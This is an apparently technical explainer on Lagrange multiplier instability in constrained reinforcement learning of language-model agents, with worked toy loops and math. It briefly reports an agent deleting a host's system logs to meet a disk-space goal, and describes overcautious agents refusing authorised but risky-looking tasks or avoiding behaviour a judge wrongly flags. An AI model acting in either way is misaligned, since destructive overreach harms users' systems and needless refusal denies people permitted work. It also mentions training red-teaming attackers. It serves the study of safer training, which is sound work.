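# Lagrange multiplier instability with noisy costs from long language-model rollouts

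## Constrained training of language-model agents

A language-model agent is a language model connected to tools. It might read a file or run a command, then use the result to choose its next step, sometimes for dozens of steps in one task. Developers improve such agents with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks, a scorer grades each attempt, and weight updates make the better-graded behaviour more likely. A single grade is awkward when an agent can complete a task but cause damage along the way, so constrained reinforcement learning uses two separate numbers, a reward to maximise and a cost to keep under a limit.

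A coding agent, for example, edits files in a repository and runs shell commands. An episode, or rollout, is one complete run on one task, from the prompt to the last tool call. Its reward is 1 if the repository's tests pass at the end and 0 if they fail. Its cost is the number of unsafe tool calls, such as commands that delete files outside the project. An episode can have both a high reward and a high cost. *A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents* (2025) describes an agent that was told to free disk space by cleaning logs. It deleted the machine's system log directory and destabilised the host, but a reward based only on free disk space would have counted the episode as a success.

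### The constrained problem

The agent's policy, written π, is the language model seen as a rule that gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given everything in the episode so far. Write J_R(π) for the average reward per episode that the policy would earn over the whole distribution of tasks, and J_C(π) for its average cost. The training problem is

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

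where d is the cost limit. With d = 0.25, the agent may make one unsafe call in every four episodes, on average. The technical name for a sequential decision problem with costs and limits of this kind is a constrained Markov decision process.

Ordinary reinforcement learning has no place for a side condition, so the usual approach folds the condition into the objective. The result is the Lagrangian:

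L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

The Lagrange multiplier λ is a nonnegative weight. Training looks for the policy that maximizes L when λ is chosen to minimize it. If a policy exceeds the limit, the bracket is positive and increasing λ lowers L without bound, so that policy cannot be the solution. If a policy is under the limit, the bracket is negative, so the minimizing λ is zero and L equals the reward. When λ is fixed, λd is constant, which leaves an ordinary reinforcement learning problem whose reward is the task reward minus λ times the cost. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) presents this as the method's main attraction, since any existing algorithm can be used to train the policy.

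In theory, solving the Lagrangian problem gives the same best value as solving the constrained problem under a condition that *Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control* (2026) calls Slater-type regularity, which essentially means that some policy has a cost strictly below the limit. A limit of exactly zero unsafe calls cannot meet this condition, because a count cannot be negative. The guarantee of reaching the best policy, however, assumes unlimited data.

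In practice training alternates between the policy and the multiplier. The derivative of L with respect to λ is −(J_C − d), so lowering L means moving λ in the direction of the violation:

λ ← max(0, λ + α(Ĵ_C − d))

Here α is a step size and Ĵ_C is the average cost measured on the latest batch of episodes. This rule is called dual ascent because, by convention, the policy minimises a loss and λ maximises it. The arithmetic is the same if the policy maximises an objective and λ minimises it. The method is older than language models, and *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) applied it to them.

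λ can settle at a positive value only if expected cost equals d, because otherwise the update rule keeps changing it. *Joint Continual Learning of Local Language Models and Cloud Offloading Decisions* (2026) proves this formally for a model whose cost is its use of a larger model in the cloud. The proof assumes an unbiased cost estimate and a policy close to optimal for the current λ.

### The multiplier as a price

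At λ = 0.5, the penalty for one unsafe call equals half the reward for a solved task, so an unsafe call is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of passing the tests by more than 50 percentage points. At the optimum, λ equals the reward that training would gain per unit of relaxed limit.

Let V(d) be the best average reward available under limit d, and let λ be the optimal multiplier for that limit. The optimal policy scores V(d) − λd on reward minus λ times cost, and no policy scores higher. The best policy for any other limit d′ scores at least V(d′) − λd′, so V(d′) ≤ V(d) + λ(d′ − d). The right side is a straight line in d′ that touches the curve V at d and never falls below it, so λ is the slope of V at d if the curve is smooth there. If λ settles at 0.5 with a limit of 0.25, then raising the limit to 0.27 would raise task success by about one percentage point.

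*CLAUSE* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that answers questions from a knowledge graph under separate budgets for graph edits, interaction steps and tokens, each with its own multiplier. The system uses the fact that each multiplier, at the optimum, gives the accuracy that one more unit of its resource would add.

### One training iteration

Suppose λ stands at 0.475, the limit is 0.25 and the step size is 0.1.

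The current policy first runs 32 episodes, four attempts at each of eight tasks. The test suite then determines the reward for each episode, and a rule or a learned cost model counts the unsafe calls. If there are 16 unsafe calls, the measured cost is 16/32 = 0.5 per episode, 0.25 over the limit, and λ rises to 0.475 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.5. With no unsafe calls, λ would fall to 0.45. Finally, the policy update changes the model's weights, using reward minus 0.5 times cost as each episode's score, and the updated model runs the next batch.

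A close published counterpart is the coding agent that Rajput and Vogelstein (2026) trained from a 7-billion-parameter model in *Pareto-Dominant Clarification*. At each turn the agent either asks the user a clarifying question or submits code, and the cost is the number of questions per episode. They also ran 32 episodes per iteration with a multiplier step size of 0.1, for 80 iterations, and also updated λ before the policy. Zhao and colleagues update λ last, so a violation in one batch affects the policy one iteration later.

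The policy update is a policy gradient step. It raises the probability of the tokens in episodes that scored above a baseline, which represents the expected score, and lowers it in episodes that scored below. The advantage is the score minus this baseline. Only tokens that the model wrote contribute to the update. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026), on safety training for tool-using agents, masks the tokens that tools returned, since the policy did not choose them.

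Two algorithms dominate, and they differ mainly in how they compute the baseline. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains a second predictor, the critic, to estimate the remaining score from each point in the episode. For constrained training, PPO usually needs one critic for reward and another for cost, and the advantage becomes the reward advantage minus λ times the cost advantage. PPO also clips its updates, so with the common setting of 0.2, it stops reinforcing a token in a good episode once the token's probability is more than 20 per cent higher than under the policy that produced the batch. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) explains that clipping keeps training stable when several gradient steps reuse the same batch. In constrained training, clipping also prevents a jump in λ from producing an equally large jump in behaviour within one iteration.

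Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) drops the critic. It samples several episodes on the same prompt and uses their mean score as the baseline. Take one task from the batch above, with λ = 0.5:

| Episode | Reward | Unsafe calls | Score | Advantage | Advantage if λ were 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 0 | −0.125 | +0.5 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | +0.875 | +0.5 |
| C | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.625 | −0.5 |
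| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.125 | −0.5 |

Without the multiplier, the update would reinforce A and B equally because both passed the tests. At λ = 0.5, the update discourages A as much as D, which was safe but failed them.

The original GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores, but the variant Dr. GRPO does not (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). GRPO uses the clipped objective too. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) combines GRPO with Lagrange multipliers. *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026) has since applied this method to language-model agents that treat simulated patients.

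### Why the multiplier moves

Many projects skip dual ascent and use hand-set weights that stay fixed for the whole run, which Girgis and colleagues describe as common practice in training large models. A fixed weight is simple and cannot oscillate, but it is hard to choose. A developer can usually state a tolerable rate of unsafe calls but does not know before training which weight would produce it.

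In Rajput and Vogelstein's results, the value of allowing an extra question falls by more than half, and then to nothing, over a modest range of limits. They trained two runs at each of three limits. The average share of unit tests passed rises from about 0.70 at a limit of 0.5 questions per episode to 0.75 at a limit of 0.75, and to 0.77 at a limit of 1. The gain per extra question allowed is therefore roughly 0.2 over the first increase and less than 0.1 over the second. Above a limit of 1 the agent had no use for more questions, and λ stayed near zero throughout training. These slopes are rough, because the two runs at the limit of 0.5 differ by 0.036. They are also not the values of λ in the training code, which rescales reward and cost advantages to equal variance before it applies the multiplier.

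The right value of λ also changes during a run. Early on, the file-editing agent may be able to finish some tasks only by using an unsafe command, so giving up that command greatly reduces its reward. Once it has learned a safe way to finish those tasks, the same restriction barely reduces reward, and the old λ is too high. Dai and colleagues adapt the multiplier for a similar reason, because a fixed ratio risks optimizing one objective at the expense of the other as the model changes.

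When Zhao and colleagues froze λ, their system answered 84.6 per cent of questions correctly, against 87.3 per cent for the full version with adaptive λ, and used 15 per cent more graph edges. But even the adaptive version reached a feasibility rate of only 0.34 in a separate test with tight budgets, compared with 0.117 for the same algorithm without multipliers.

With dual ascent, the developer no longer chooses a fixed λ but must choose an initial λ and a step size. *Lagrangian Methods*, part of the documentation for the safe reinforcement learning library OmniSafe, warns that a large value for either can leave the agent with low reward, while small values can leave it violating the constraint.

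### A limit on the average

The constraint J_C ≤ d limits the average cost over episodes. If d is 0.25, a batch of 32 episodes with eight unsafe calls meets the limit exactly. The multiplier responds in the same way whether eight episodes contain one unsafe call each or the agent makes all eight in a single episode and wrecks the machine.

Dai and colleagues initially required every response to every prompt to be safe, but they constrained the average cost instead because reinforcement learning offers no straightforward way to guarantee the stricter condition. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) shows that an average constraint can allow many unsafe responses. The paper's cost model scores safe responses below zero and unsafe ones above it, so a response at −10 offsets another at +5, and the pair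 counts as safe on average. One experiment started with a model whose average cost already met the limit although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Training on the average constraint did not improve safety further, but training with negative costs set to zero reduced the number of unsafe responses.

The same kind of offsetting can happen between tasks. Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* that an agent trained under many different budgets with one pooled constraint can exceed the tight budgets and compensate by staying well under the generous ones. They therefore use a separate constraint for each budget.

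One partial remedy is to redefine the cost. Girgis and colleagues assign a cost of 1 to any episode that contains a violation and 0 to any other. The limit then applies to the violation rate, so d = 0.05 allows violations in 5 per cent of episodes. However, this cost does not measure severity, which can matter as much as frequency. In one simulated walking task in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one method went over its budget in 18 per cent of episodes and a rival in 36 per cent, but their average excess was about the same because the first method's overshoots were twice as large.

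The limit also does not hold at every moment. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) lists violations while λ is still converging as a known weakness of the method. The multiplier is not used after training, so the agent relies on its learned behaviour alone and can still exceed the limit. One of the agents that Rajput and Vogelstein trained with a limit of 0.75 questions asked 0.78 on held-out problems. If a single unsafe call would be a disaster, the agent needs a check that blocks the call when it happens. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics and other embodied systems, reaches the same conclusion about robots.

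### What the loop depends on

Whether λ settles at a useful value depends on how far expected cost falls when λ rises, how accurately Ĵ_C measures that cost, and how long a change in λ takes to affect the measurement. The convergence proof in *LACONIC* (2026), a paper on limiting the length of model responses, assumes that cost never increases with λ and never changes too steeply. If cost changes steeply with λ, λ can oscillate even when every cost is exact. Ĵ_C can be inaccurate because it comes from a small batch and often from a cost model that makes mistakes. Rajput and Vogelstein attribute unstable multiplier updates to their small batches. A change in λ affects measured cost only after the policy has learned and new episodes have run.

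## Why the multiplier oscillates even with exact costs

Even when every cost is exact, so that Ĵ_C always equals J_C, the multiplier can overshoot and oscillate for many iterations. λ keeps rising until cost is back at the limit, even after λ has passed the value where it should settle. By then, the policy has spent several iterations learning under too high a penalty.

### A loop worked by hand

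A single number x can stand in for the whole policy. Let x be the policy's expected cost and let its reward be 3x − x²/2, so that the agent earns more by allowing more cost, up to x = 3. The cost limit is 2. The slope of reward minus λ times cost is 3 − x − λ, and the policy update moves x along that slope. With a policy step of 0.1 and a dual step of 0.5, one iteration is

x ← x + 0.1(3 − x − λ)

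λ ← max(0, λ + 0.5(x − 2))

Both lines use the values of x and λ from the previous iteration. x and λ stop changing only at x = 2 and λ = 1.

The run starts at x = 3, the policy that reward alone would produce, with λ = 0. In the first iteration x stays at 3 and λ rises to 0.5. In the second, x falls to 2.95 and λ reaches 1.

| Step | Cost x | λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 2.95 | 1.00 |
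| 4 | 2.72 | 1.90 |
| 8 | 1.99 | 2.82 |
| 11 | 1.51 | 2.55 |
| 14 | 1.30 | 1.68 |
| 20 | 1.75 | 0.00 |
| 29 | 2.38 | 0.79 |
| 37 | 1.94 | 1.70 |

λ reaches the right value after two steps, but the policy has barely moved by then. Because x is still 0.95 over the limit, λ keeps climbing and peaks at 2.82 in step 8, just as x gets back to the limit. The penalty is then nearly three times the right value, so x keeps falling, to 1.30 at step 14. Reward there is 3.05, compared with 4 at the limit. By step 20 λ has dropped to zero, x climbs again, and a second violation begins at step 23.

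### Damping and forcing

The multiplier oscillates like a weight on a spring. *Constrained Differential Optimization* (Platt and Barr, 1988) derived this motion in continuous time for neural networks with extra units that estimate Lagrange multipliers. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) restated the derivation for reinforcement learning.

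Write θ for the policy's parameters, f for the negative of the reward and g for the violation J_C − d. Dots mark rates of change over training time. The two updates become

θ̇ = −∇f − λ∇g

λ̇ = ρg

where ρ is the dual step divided by the policy step, 5 in the toy loop. Differentiating the first equation gives θ̈ = −(∇²f + λ∇²g)θ̇ − λ̇∇g. Substituting the second for λ̇ removes the multiplier's rate of change:

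θ̈ + Aθ̇ + ρg∇g = 0, with A = ∇²f + λ∇²g

The last term on the left is the forcing term, which pulls the policy back towards the limit like a spring, harder the further away it is. The middle term is the damping, which resists motion and shrinks the oscillation. The matrix A contains the curvature of the penalised objective, so the damping comes from the curvature of the reward and the cost with respect to the policy. The toy loop reduces to ẍ + ẋ + 5(x − 2) = 0.

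The first term is inertia. Plain gradient descent has none, because the slope sets the speed and motion stops where the slope is zero. Here λ accumulates past violations, so it keeps pushing the policy in the same direction after the policy reaches the limit.

Platt and Barr prove convergence with an energy argument. The energy E = ½|θ̇|² + ½ρg² is the sum of a kinetic term and a term that grows with the constraint violation. Its rate of change is −θ̇ᵀAθ̇. If A is positive definite, meaning the objective curves upward in every direction, the energy falls whenever the policy moves. A policy whose parameters stay bounded then comes to rest on the constraint. This always holds for a quadratic objective with linear constraints. The argument treats the constraint as an equality, which matches dual ascent while λ stays above zero.

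Without the curvature, the oscillations may not die out. Platt and Barr tried to recover a code word from a noisy signal, a problem with a linear objective and a nonlinear constraint, and got undamped oscillation until they added a quadratic penalty. *Analog Circuits for Constrained Optimization* describes an electronic circuit that runs the multiplier method with voltages as variables. Stronger constraint forces made this circuit oscillate around the constraint before it settled.

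For a neural network policy, A may not be positive definite. The curvature varies with the policy's parameters and can be negative in some directions, and movement in those directions adds energy to the oscillation.

### The quarter-cycle lag

Since λ̇ = ρg, the multiplier is a running total of past violations, scaled by ρ. It rises as long as cost exceeds the limit, so it peaks when cost falls back to the limit. In a steady oscillation, λ therefore lags the violation by a quarter of a cycle, or 90 degrees. Control engineers call this kind of rule integral control. Stooke and colleagues found the 90-degree shift in the training curves of a simulated four-legged robot and describe it as characteristic of a badly tuned integral controller.

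The lag leads to errors on both sides of the limit. In steps 8 to 15 of the toy loop, the policy complies but λ is still above 1, so the agent gives up reward unnecessarily. A coding agent, for example, might avoid useful shell commands that carry little risk. In steps 23 to 30, cost is over the limit but λ is still below 1 because it has only just begun to rise from zero.

### When the loop oscillates and when it diverges

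Let u = x − 2 and v = λ − 1 be the distances from the target, and write η for the policy step, α for the dual step and a for the curvature of the reward, which is 1 in the toy loop. As long as λ stays above zero, one iteration is

u ← (1 − ηa)u − ηv

v ← v + αu

Now look for solutions in which both distances change by the same factor z at every step. They exist when

z² − (2 − ηa)z + (1 − ηa + ηα) = 0

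The multiplier oscillates when the roots are complex, which happens when (2 − ηa)² < 4(1 − ηa + ηα), or equivalently α > ηa²/4. The squared magnitude of each complex root equals the product of the two roots, 1 − ηa + ηα. The oscillations grow when this product exceeds 1, that is, when α > a.

The toy loop's dual step of 0.5 is 20 times the oscillation threshold of 0.025 and half the divergence threshold of 1.

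| Dual step α | Steps per cycle | Size after one cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | no oscillation | – |
| 0.1 | 69 | 4% |
| 0.5 | 28 | 49% |
| 1 | 20 | 100% |
| 1.5 | 16 | 149% |

These figures describe the linear loop, which ignores the floor at λ = 0. In the run above, the floor holds λ at zero during steps 20 to 23, so the second peak is 0.70 above the target rather than the 0.89 the linear rule would predict. When α exceeds a, each cycle restarts from λ = 0, so the oscillation repeats forever instead of growing without limit.

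The continuous equation has no divergence threshold, since any positive curvature eventually damps it. It also predicts that each cycle of the toy loop will be only 24% as large as the last. The loop's actual cycles shrink more slowly because it takes finite steps using old information. If λ is updated first and the policy update uses the new value, as in the earlier coding-agent iteration, each cycle is 23% as large as the last and the divergence threshold rises from 1 to 38. Oscillation still begins at about the same dual step, 0.026, so changing the update order makes the loop much more stable but does not remove the cause of the oscillation.

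The units of cost also affect the oscillation. Multiplying the cost and its limit by k makes the multiplier respond k times as strongly, and each unit of λ then moves the policy k times as far, so the effect is the same as multiplying α by k². For example, changing the cost from unsafe calls per episode to unsafe calls per hundred episodes is equivalent to multiplying α by 10,000. Platt and Barr observed that raising k first produces damped oscillation, then faster oscillation and slower convergence.

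Real training does not follow the table exactly. A larger dual step makes the toy loop less stable, but in their robot experiments Stooke and colleagues found that it made the cost oscillations shorter and smaller until they disappeared. The multiplier then jumped between extremes, and reward fell. One likely reason for the difference is that their method divided the policy objective by 1 + λ, so a huge λ could not produce a huge policy step. Because the cost curve can be flat while the multiplier is unstable, it helps to plot both.

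### Average, last iterate and every iterate

Papers on constrained training often state that a primal-dual method (one that updates the policy and the multiplier together) "converges". This can mean that the average over all training iterations approaches the optimum, or that the final policy does. In either case, some policies during training may still exceed the cost limit.

The average is the easiest to control. Dual ascent never sets λ below λ + α(J_C − d), so adding up K iterations gives

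sum of (J_C − d) ≤ (final λ − initial λ)/α

If λ stays bounded, dividing by K shows that the average violation approaches zero or falls below it, even if the individual policies swing widely. The first 19 policies of the toy run (steps 0 to 18) have an average cost of 2.01, but eight of them exceed the limit, by 0.71 on average.

Müller, Alatur and colleagues call this error cancellation in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024). In the plain sum, which they call weak regret, an overly cautious policy offsets a violating one, so an algorithm can have zero weak regret and still be unsafe in every second episode. Strong regret adds up only the positive parts, so caution in one episode does not offset a violation in another. They attribute the gap between the two to real oscillation in the method, so a better proof for the same algorithm would not close it.

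A guarantee on the average applies to a mixture policy, which picks one of the saved policies at random for each episode. Hardly anyone would deploy a language model that way. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026) point out in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* that the deployed model is the last iterate. In the toy loop, stopping at step 14 gives an overcautious policy with a cost of 1.30, while stopping at step 29 gives a policy with a cost of 2.38.

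Li and colleagues give a simple case in which the last iterate fails. One player picks x to maximise xᵀAy and the other picks y to minimise it, where A is now a full-rank matrix that couples the two. This objective is bilinear, meaning linear in each player's variable, and has no curvature at all. The updates are

x ← x + αAy

y ← y − αAᵀx

For each singular value σ of A, the combined update has eigenvalues 1 ± iασ. Their magnitude is √(1 + α²σ²), which is above 1 for every positive step size α, so the iterates spiral away from the solution. The toy loop also diverges when its curvature is removed, with each cycle about twice the size of the one before until λ hits its floor. Without a bound on the iterates, even their average can fail to converge. The standard scheme that Müller and colleagues analyse keeps λ between zero and a fixed maximum.

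This example has no curvature on either side. It therefore does not by itself support Li and colleagues' conclusion that standard methods may fail in the last iterate even when the policy's objective is strongly concave, as it is with the usual penalty for drifting from a reference model. The toy loop is strongly concave in x and linear in λ, and its last iterate converges whenever α is below a. *Linear Convergence of the Primal-Dual Gradient Method for Convex-Concave Saddle Point Problems* (2018) shows more generally that curvature on one side is enough for geometric convergence if the coupling matrix has full column rank. With a single constraint, the rank condition requires only that λ has some effect on the policy. Li and colleagues' concern is better founded for real training, where the objective is not concave in the network's weights. They propose updating both sides using predicted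 gradients.

Müller and colleagues get last-iterate convergence by adding curvature to both sides. They reward the policy for randomness and add a term (τ/2)λ² for the multiplier, whose update becomes

λ ← max(0, (1 − ητ)λ + η(J_C − d))

up to the cap on λ, with the same step η for both players. Old violations now fade from memory, which damps the swings. The price is a small bias, since a positive λ can rest only where the violation equals τλ, so τ has to be small. In their tests in simple environments, strong regret grew more slowly than the number of episodes with this change and did not without it.

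The proof covers problems with finitely many states and actions, and its rate is slow. *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (2024) bounds total violation after T episodes at roughly T to the power 0.93. The bound on average violation per episode therefore shrinks like T to the power −0.07, so halving it takes about 20,000 times as many episodes. Actual runs may do much better than this upper limit, but it is too loose to use for planning a training run.

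Requiring every iterate to be safe is stricter still, and removing the oscillation can increase the total violation. With α = 0.025, the toy loop approaches the limit from above and never crosses it, so every policy in the run violates the constraint. The violations add up to 1/0.025 = 40. The oscillating run with α = 0.5 accumulates about 12, so the smoother run does more damage if the agent's tools act on real systems during training.

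### Separating the timescales

The classical way to make the last iterate converge is to let the policy learn much faster than the multiplier changes. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) gives the exact conditions on the multiplier step size α_k and the policy step size η_k at iteration k. Each sequence must sum to infinity, so that learning never stalls, and its squares must have a finite sum, so that noise averages out. The ratio α_k/η_k must also go to zero.

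In the limit, the policy is always at its best response to the current λ. In the toy loop, the best response is x = 3 − λ, so the dual update becomes λ ← λ + α(1 − λ). This update is first-order and has no inertia, and λ approaches 1 without overshoot for any α up to 1.

Under this condition, and with bounded noise and stable iterates, Tessler and colleagues prove that the policy and multiplier converge with probability one to a fixed point. The fixed point meets the cost limit if values are bounded and every local minimum of the cost is within the limit. The theorem does not guarantee the best policy that meets the limit or bound the time to convergence. The policy can also violate the limit before it converges, and Stooke and colleagues note that there may be many violations when the multiplier is slow.

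Step sizes of 1/k for the multiplier and k to the power −0.6 for the policy, where k is the iteration number, would satisfy the condition. But after 80 iterations, the length of Rajput and Vogelstein's coding runs, their ratio has fallen only from 1 to 0.17. Many implementations use constant step sizes, so the ratio never falls. Tessler and colleagues' own robot experiments show a gap between theorem and practice. They limited average motor torque to 25%, but three of six simulated robots finished slightly above the limit, the worst at 26.7%, and another finished far below it, at 15.2%.

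Local stability does not require a vanishing ratio. Fiez (2020), in *Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria*, proves that some finite ratio is enough to make a well-behaved local solution stable. A stable loop can still oscillate. In the toy loop, every α below 1 is stable, but only values up to 0.025 keep it from oscillating.

### Waves in language-model training

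This kind of oscillation has appeared in early experiments training small language models. *DiveR-CT* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025; first released in 2024) trained a GPT-2 model to write prompts that provoke unsafe answers from a chat assistant, a practice known as red teaming. The model was rewarded mainly for variety. One constraint required the answers to reach a set average score from a classifier of unsafe text, and another limited gibberish. The cost in the first constraint was therefore the negative of the unsafe score, and a violation meant that the attacks were too harmless.

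The safety cost rose and fell in waves during training, and λ followed with a slight delay. In one run, λ quickly rose to its cap and stayed there for roughly the first 200 steps. This resembles the toy loop's first climb, since the untrained attacker succeeded about once in a thousand attempts and so began far from its limit. The classifier's scores were not exact costs, so noise may have contributed to the oscillation, but noise alone would not explain why λ changed direction after the cost did.

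Zhao, Xu and colleagues thought the oscillations helped. Whenever the attacker satisfied the constraint, λ fell and the reward for variety dominated, which they believe acted as a small "reset" that pushed the attacker towards new topics. They were more interested in the prompts collected throughout training than in the final policy, so a guarantee on the average is the relevant one. With required unsafe scores of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the attack success rates were 49%, 69% and 87%. The benefit of the resets is still a conjecture, because their ablations changed the gibberish penalty and the variety reward but did not remove the oscillations.

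*RedRFT* (Zheng, Ma et al., 2025) rebuilt five red-teaming methods, including DiveR-CT, on a common codebase, again with GPT-2. With a limit on gibberish, standard dual ascent depended heavily on its step size, and a poor choice made λ oscillate severely and destabilised training. The gibberish multiplier had oscillated only slightly in the original DiveR-CT runs, so the type of constraint does not alone determine whether a loop is stable.

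Their remedy replaces the dual objective with a cross-entropy loss, the standard loss for yes-or-no classification:

−(1 − y) ln(1 − λ) − y ln λ

Here y is 1 if the average cost is over the limit and 0 otherwise. With step size α, a violation raises λ by α/λ, and compliance lowers it by α/(1 − λ). The size of the violation no longer affects the update, so one very bad batch cannot move λ too far. A λ close to 1 also falls quickly once the policy complies, so the policy is over-penalized for less time. Zheng and colleagues report a steadier multiplier and fewer gibberish prompts, with toxicity scores still high.

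The logarithms keep λ between 0 and 1, so the rule cannot enforce a constraint that needs a λ above 1 unless the developer rescales the cost. The rule also moves λ as much for a tiny violation as for a large one, so even with exact costs, λ would keep stepping up and down as the policy hovered around the limit. The tests used one constraint and short, single-turn prompts, which are very different from a tool-using agent's episodes.

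## What noise and error in the cost model do to the multiplier

Using measured cost instead of exact cost in the multiplier update introduces two kinds of error into λ. Sampling noise comes from running only a few episodes per update and makes λ fluctuate around the right value. It shrinks as batches grow and averages out over many updates. Cost-model error moves λ towards a wrong value, and neither larger batches nor more updates remove it. For example, a judge that flags 5% of clean episodes will still flag about 5% of them in a batch of a million.

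### Sampling noise in one batch

Suppose an episode has a cost of 1 if it contains a violation and 0 otherwise, and the limit and the policy's true violation rate are both 5%. The multiplier λ should then stay constant, but the measured rate from n independent episodes has a standard error of √(0.05 × 0.95/n). This is 2.7 percentage points with 64 episodes per update, more than half the limit, and about 1.0 with 512.

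A batch of 64 contains 3.2 violations on average, and counts this small have a lopsided distribution. About 4% of batches contain no violations. About 60% contain three or fewer, so the measured rate falls below the limit and λ decreases. One batch in ten contains six or more, a measured rate of at least 9.4%. A plot of λ therefore tends to show many small declines and a few sharp jumps, even though the policy has not changed.

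The formula assumes independent episodes, but GRPO samples several episodes on the same prompt, and some prompts lead to violations more often than others. If 64 episodes come from eight prompts, and violations within a group have a correlation of 0.2, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + 7 × 0.2 = 2.4. The standard error rises to 4.2 points, the same as for a batch of 27 independent episodes. Using more prompts with fewer episodes per prompt would reduce this noise without adding episodes, but it would make the group baselines noisier.

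Noise averages out only if its mean is zero, and collecting episodes in parallel can temporarily break that condition. In *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*, Shmueli and Shperberg (2026) train teams of simulated agents mostly inside a learned simulator but set λ from the cost of real episodes. Their trainer uses episodes in the order they finish. In a battle game, a team that loses every unit finishes early, so costly episodes can arrive first. They prove that with W parallel workers, the expected total error from this ordering is at most 2(W − 1) times the largest possible episode cost, however long the run, so the average error approaches zero as the run continues. The proof assumes that every episode is counted once it finishes. If the training code discards slow episodes and their costs differ from those of other episodes, the bias is permanent.

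### How the errors accumulate in λ

With a dual step of 1, a typical error in a 64-episode batch moves λ by 0.027. That error stays in λ, and the next update adds another. If the policy did not respond, the errors would add up like the steps of a random walk, and after 100 updates λ would typically be 0.27 away from where it started. If the right value is 0.5, that is enough to lower or raise the penalty by about half.

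Larger batches help less than the standard error suggests if the developer also raises the dual step. The 100 updates use 6,400 episodes. If the same episodes arrive in batches of 512, with a dual step of 8 so that λ responds as strongly per episode, there are only 12 or 13 updates. But each adds a larger error to λ, which again ends up about 0.27 away. Over a fixed number of episodes, the size of this random walk depends on the dual step divided by the batch size.

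In practice the policy does respond, which keeps λ from wandering off indefinitely. The toy loop of the previous section, with its limit of 2 and dual step of 0.5, shows what happens instead. If its cost counts unsafe calls that occur independently of one another, the measured cost from 32 episodes has a standard error of √(2/32) = 0.25. The noisy dual update is

λ ← max(0, λ + 0.5(x + ε − 2))

where ε is the sampling error. One error of typical size moves λ by 0.125. To find the long-run spread, ignore the floor at zero and solve for the variances that one iteration leaves unchanged. The variance of λ comes out at 2.84 times the variance of ε, and that of the true cost x at 0.51 times. The standard deviation of λ is therefore 0.42, around a correct value of 1, and the policy's true cost varies by 0.18 around the limit.

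The oscillation in this loop would die away without noise, but each noisy batch starts a new small one with the loop's natural period of 28 steps. Together these oscillations form an irregular swing that never stops, so a stable loop can look unstable. A developer can tell a noisy stable loop from an unstable one by running more episodes per update while keeping the dual step fixed. Quadrupling the episodes halves a swing caused by noise but leaves one caused by too large a dual step at about the same size.

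A smaller dual step also reduces the noise in λ. Reducing the step from 0.5 to 0.1 lowers the standard deviation in the toy loop from 0.42 to 0.08. As the step approaches the divergence threshold of 1, the standard deviation of the linear loop grows without bound because old oscillations barely fade. However, a small step also makes λ respond slowly to real violations. The extra terms in PID control react faster, but they pass batch noise into λ more directly.

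### Bias from the floor at zero

Errors above and below the limit cancel only while λ can move both ways. Suppose the limit is 5%, the dual step is 1, λ starts at zero, and the measured rates in two batches are 2% and 8%. If the 8% batch comes first, λ rises to 0.03 and then returns to zero. If the 2% batch comes first, λ stays at zero because it cannot go negative, and then rises to 0.03. The measured rate averages 5% in both cases, but the average λ is above zero because λ is sometimes positive and never negative.

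The effect is largest when the policy is close to the limit but does not need a penalty to stay there. If its true violation rate remains at 5%, the average λ after 100 updates with 64 episodes each is about 0.20, although the right value is zero. The agent then loses a fifth of the reward for a solved task each time an episode violates the constraint. At a true rate of 4%, λ falls back between jumps, and its long-run average is only about 0.02. Both averages scale with the dual step size.

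In a real run, a positive λ lowers the violation rate, which limits the bias, but it also makes the policy slightly too cautious. Each time the floor stops λ from going negative, it discards credit for a low-cost batch. If λ does not grow over a long run, average measured cost must therefore be below the limit by the amount discarded.

### Cost-model error as a shifted limit

Now suppose a judge decides which episodes contain violations. It catches 90% of the episodes that do and wrongly flags 5% of those that do not. If the true violation rate is p, the measured rate is

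0.9p + 0.05(1 − p) = 0.05 + 0.85p

A measured limit of 5% then requires a true rate of zero. At a true rate of 1%, well within the intended limit, the measured rate is 5.85%. With a dual step of 1, λ rises by 0.85 every 100 updates and keeps rising until it reaches a cap or the agent stops committing violations. If the judge flagged 8% of clean episodes, λ would rise by 0.03 per update even for an agent that never commits a violation.

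The agent can still lower the measured rate by avoiding clean behaviour that the judge tends to flag. It might stop using shell commands or decline tasks that mention passwords. *AgentBoundary* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,000 families of tasks to separate apparent risk from actual permission. GPT-5.5 blocked 99.5% of unauthorised actions that looked routine, but it completed only 28.7% of authorised tasks that looked risky. This shows how much permitted work an overcautious agent can fail to do, though not how GPT-5.5 came to behave this way. False flags are most likely on tasks like these. In an extreme case, Shmueli and Shperberg fixed λ in their battle game at five times the value that gives cost and reward equal weight, and their agents avoided combat and won no battles.

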